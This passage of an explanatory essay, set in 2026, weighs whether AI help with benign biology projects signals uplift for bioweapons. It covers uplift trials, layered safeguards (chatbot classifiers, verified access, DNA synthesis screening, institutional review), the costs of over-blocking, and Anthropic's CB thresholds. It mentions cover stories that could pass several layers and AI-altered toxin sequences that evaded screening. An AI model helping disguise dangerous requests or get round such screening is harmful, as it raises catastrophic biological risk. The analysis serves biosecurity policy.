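Rosie's vaccine does well on all four criteria. The bromide experiment does badly on two of them, but it endangered the man himself, so it is more a medical safety problem than a misuse problem. Research on a contagious virus can be legitimate and still need far more oversight than either project. Openness and accountability matter most when a product can spread, because the people at risk can't consent or protect themselves.

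These criteria apply to projects, and a person who has finished a harmless project might start a different one. They are also much easier for an ethics committee to apply than for a chatbot, because a committee can call the laboratory and ask who is in charge, while a chatbot usually has only the user's description. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

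### Does benign uplift warn of harmful uplift?

Those who see a warning in projects like Conyngham's argue that general skills carry over. A chatbot that helps people read scientific papers, choose between methods and work out why an experiment failed can help with many kinds of biology. Trials of uplift depend on this assumption. Hong and colleagues asked novices to produce a harmless virus because asking them to produce a dangerous one would have been unethical, and the result is evidence about misuse only if skills carry over at least partly.

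Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he thinks AI scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have refuted the claim that the tacit knowledge barrier could never be overcome. People who doubted the danger of misuse had for years called tacit knowledge the main barrier. In early 2025 the best model scored about 45% on the test's questions about failed experiments, while the best teams of human experts scored about 40%. Moulange concedes that a written test can't measure how well someone handles a pipette. But he points out that some groups that tried to make biological weapons failed partly through basic mistakes, and thinks AI could now help people avoid some of them.

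The opposing argument is that Conyngham succeeded through open cooperation. He could tell everyone what he wanted, and his goal made people want to help. Someone planning an attack would have to hide their purpose from the people whose expertise they needed, or do without them. In an earlier invented example, the same improvement in planning added 27 percentage points for people whose plans specialists carried out, but only six for people who did the manual work themselves. Few people want to cause mass harm, and Moulange agrees that this lack of intent is an important barrier, though he stresses that some people do have the intent.

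This second argument is convincing for a lone amateur but weaker for people who already have laboratories. Trained people need less help from strangers, so strangers have fewer chances to refuse them. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) also describes the people Anthropic blocked as scientists.

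Five cases can't establish how common misuse is among scientists. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, and a specialist's detailed questions may be easier to notice than a beginner's vague ones. Institutions can't refuse a harmful project unless they recognise it as harmful.

The two sides are partly talking about different people. Skill in planning treatments would probably also help in planning weapons, but someone making a weapon mostly wouldn't get the cooperation that Conyngham received. His success is therefore a stronger warning about groups that have a laboratory and lack only good plans than about untrained people working alone.

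A rough calculation shows how little a single success should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current chatbots give untrained people substantial help with weapons. If so, they think a story like Rosie's had an 80% chance of appearing by now, and if not, a 60% chance. Bayes' rule then gives a new estimate of

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 13%.

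The numbers are invented, but the two chances should be fairly close, because a university's willingness to make a vaccine for a dying dog doesn't depend on whether chatbots help with weapons.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The most direct test would be a trial that varies both AI access and human cooperation. Researchers could give all participants the same harmless project, let half consult specialists, and randomly give AI to half of each group. If AI helped only the people who could consult specialists, this would support the view that cooperation explains Conyngham's success. If it helped people working alone just as much, benign successes would be a more serious warning about misuse.

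Researchers could also test several models on two sets of harmless tasks, one resembling treatment design and the other using safe stand-ins for the work that worries biosecurity experts. If the models that help people most with the first set also help them most with the second, uplift in treatment design probably carries over to the worrying work. If the two kinds of uplift are only weakly correlated, developers might be able to reduce the danger while keeping much of the benefit.

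Hong and colleagues tested models without safety filters. Adding a group that uses the models with filters on would show how much of any uplift remains for a member of the public.

The claim that institutions would refuse a harmful project needs evidence too. Laboratories and DNA suppliers could report how many requests they turn down and the general reasons, and independent auditors could check whether they ask enough questions. AI developers could report how many of the people they block have scientific training, without publishing what those people asked.

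Moulange says governments hold classified information about attempts to obtain biological weapons, so some of the relevant evidence will stay secret. There is also little public information about AI's benefits, though nobody has reason to classify it. He knows of no regular survey of how much AI helps top life scientists, and has heard only from individuals, especially doctoral students, who find it transformational.

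### Layers of control in late 2026

A harmful digital design is still several steps from being a physical threat. Wong and Tee (2026) explain in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* that someone has to turn it into genetic material, assemble that material correctly and test it in a laboratory. Different organisations can intervene at different steps, so if one makes a mistake, another may still be able to prevent harm.

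**Model safeguards** are the earliest layer. Some developers leave dangerous material out of training. Wong and Tee write that the developers of Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Chatbot developers also use classifiers to catch dangerous requests or answers.

The launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how blunt classifiers can be. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut redirected biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. People could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecule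 design still went to Claude Opus 5.

**Verified access** lets legitimate researchers past some of these restrictions by using some information a classifier lacks about who is asking and why. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biologists and chemists would stay limited to Opus-class models for the time being. Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme for life scientists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and had enrolled the first participants. By 9 November it had expanded the programme, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invited organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply.

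Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos, whose safeguards are more permissive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to monitor safety. This adds some accountability after organisations gain access.

Verified access favours people who belong to institutions. Conyngham, a dog owner with a background in machine learning, isn't a life science professional, so someone in his position would probably have to apply through a university partner. That is a reasonable condition for dangerous work, but much of what ChatGPT did for him was help him reach the universities, before he had a partner to apply through. The loss from restricting access may still be smaller than it seems, because he started with a chatbot from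 2024 and the model that Fable 5 falls back on is newer, dating from July 2026.

**Screening by DNA synthesis companies** happens when someone orders genetic material. A company that follows good practice compares each order with known dangerous sequences, refuses or investigates any match, and may report the customer. Screening doesn't depend on whether the customer used a chatbot, or which one.

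Screening needs continual updating because AI can produce designs that existing lists don't cover. Moulange describes a study by Microsoft researchers that found screening software could miss some AI-altered versions of a known toxin. The researchers never made the toxin, so they could only predict by computer whether the altered versions would work. In September 2026, Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in US protection.

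**Institutional review** covers the laboratory work. A biosafety committee considers whether the organisms in an experiment could infect staff or escape. Rosie's vaccine went through ethics review, which isn't designed to detect misuse but did bring an experienced vet into the project. Gounder found that the US government had still not restricted dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities. She writes that Anthropic blocked the five chats voluntarily and that "there are no legal guardrails" against such use of AI.

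The layers were uneven in late 2026. At least one major developer had strict filters and a growing access programme, but much depended on what companies and institutions chose to do.

Several imperfect layers can work well together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if every attempt that gets past the first layer has a cover story that also works on the other two, 1 in 10 gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. A layer that checks something new, such as the customer's identity, is therefore more useful than another that relies on the same description of the project.

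### The cost of blocking too much

Because very few people who ask about biology want to hurt anyone, even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people. If 10 of the 1,000,000 people who use a chatbot for biology are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 10 malicious users and 10,000 innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Innocent |
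|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | about 990,000 |

The filter flags about 10 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 1,000 flagged users is malicious. Catching 100% of malicious users instead of 99% would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the innocent users flagged to about 1,000, so about 1 in 100 flagged users would be malicious.

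Filters in use usually screen requests rather than people, so heavy users are more likely to face false alarms. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, someone who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A researcher who works with a chatbot every day would be flagged repeatedly.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on uplift. Suppose that AI raises a malicious person's chance of causing a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that a disaster would do $10 billion of damage. Blocking one such person then prevents an expected $10 million of damage. Blocking 9.9 of them prevents $99 million, or $9,900 for each of the 10,000 innocent people flagged. On these invented figures, the filter is worthwhile if being flagged costs an innocent person less than that on average.

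The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If there is one malicious user instead of ten, or the uplift is a tenth as large, the break-even cost falls to $990. If blocked users get the same help elsewhere, the filter prevents nothing. But if misuse could cause a pandemic that does trillions of dollars of damage, preventing even a tiny uplift could justify a lot of inconvenience.

Being flagged also affects some users far more than others. A student who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model loses almost nothing, but a company that can't use the best model to develop a drug may lose months. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so this figure understates the effect on biologists, for whom the safeguards blocked nearly everything at launch.

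An anonymous biologist made the case against such restrictions in Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), a guest post on a blog. All technology is dual-use, the biologist argues, so Anthropic should have to demonstrate that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm to benefit. The post also warns that talk of danger invites clumsy government action. Anthropic's chief executive had called for regulation of AI, and the US government responded with export controls on the company's new models. (Anthropic has since announced that the controls on Mythos 5 were lifted.)

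Defenders of broad blocking reply that it gives developers time to build better protections, even though it affects far more innocent users than malicious ones. Both positions depend on numbers nobody has. Anthropic hasn't shown how many malicious users there are or how much its models raise their chances of success, and its critics can't say how much beneficial research the filters have prevented.

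With so little data, it makes sense to set a filter's strictness by the worst possible outcome. Work on products that can spread deserves a strict filter, even if most of the people it stops are innocent, while a treatment for one patient or one dog deserves a much looser one. Anthropic's August update moved partly in this direction by allowing everyday medical questions. But its restriction on designing molecules still covers much work whose products couldn't spread, and verified access is the better tool for such work.

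### How Anthropic turns evidence into decisions

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which would normally take rare expertise to make.

In September 2026 Anthropic decided, as a precaution, to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. According to the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), it did so because Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as reaching the threshold. In its summary of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model has reached it.

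This is a sensible way to use weak evidence. Hong and colleagues' trial could not establish a modest uplift or rule one out, and a company that waited for a conclusive trial might wait through several generations of models. The drawback is that the label "CB-1" now describes how Anthropic protects a model more reliably than it describes what people can do with it. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's fastest small model, has the label, although Anthropic used only automated tests to assess its weapons risk, with no human participants.

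Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the higher threshold. Expert testers found that the model struggled to come up with original ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than its CB-1 rules alone would suggest, restricting some research that could be useful as well as harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same CB-1 label but only the narrower safeguards. Developers can therefore adjust protection by degrees, even when their published thresholds are all-or-nothing.

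In November Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold either. In the company's exercises, people using the model had 16 hours to write research plans, and experts graded none of the plans above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

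The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with this decision but doubts the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic has not explained what result would count as crossing the line. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back.

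One of Anthropic's measures supports his complaint. Graders estimate how long the plans would have taken to reproduce without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but it was 72.5 days in the earlier exercise with Mythos 5, a weaker model. The exercises and graders probably differed, so the estimates can't be compared directly, and no particular number of days could serve as a warning threshold. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants also thought they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, but that kind of impression proved unreliable in the laboratory trial.

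A jump could also come without a new release to trigger a test, if users find a better way to check the model's ideas. Repeating the exercises after release, with people who have had months to practise, would help detect this.

Anthropic also changed the higher threshold itself in May 2026. It had covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" with new weapons, and now covers only models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card, but Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it made the threshold strictly harder to cross, because other kinds of help no longer count.

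In June, soon after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but described the judgement as "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the older wording, that finding might have been enough to put the model over the threshold. Anthropic still applied stricter biology safeguards to the public version, but the new wording made the threshold a less useful warning to outsiders.

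Human judgement will remain part of these decisions, since the newest automated test for the higher threshold known to MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, was from May. Anthropic could make that judgement easier to check by announcing before each exercise which scores would change its decision. It could also repeat one exercise unchanged with each model and include a group working without AI. A rise in scores would then measure uplift, and outsiders would know in advance how large a rise should worry them.
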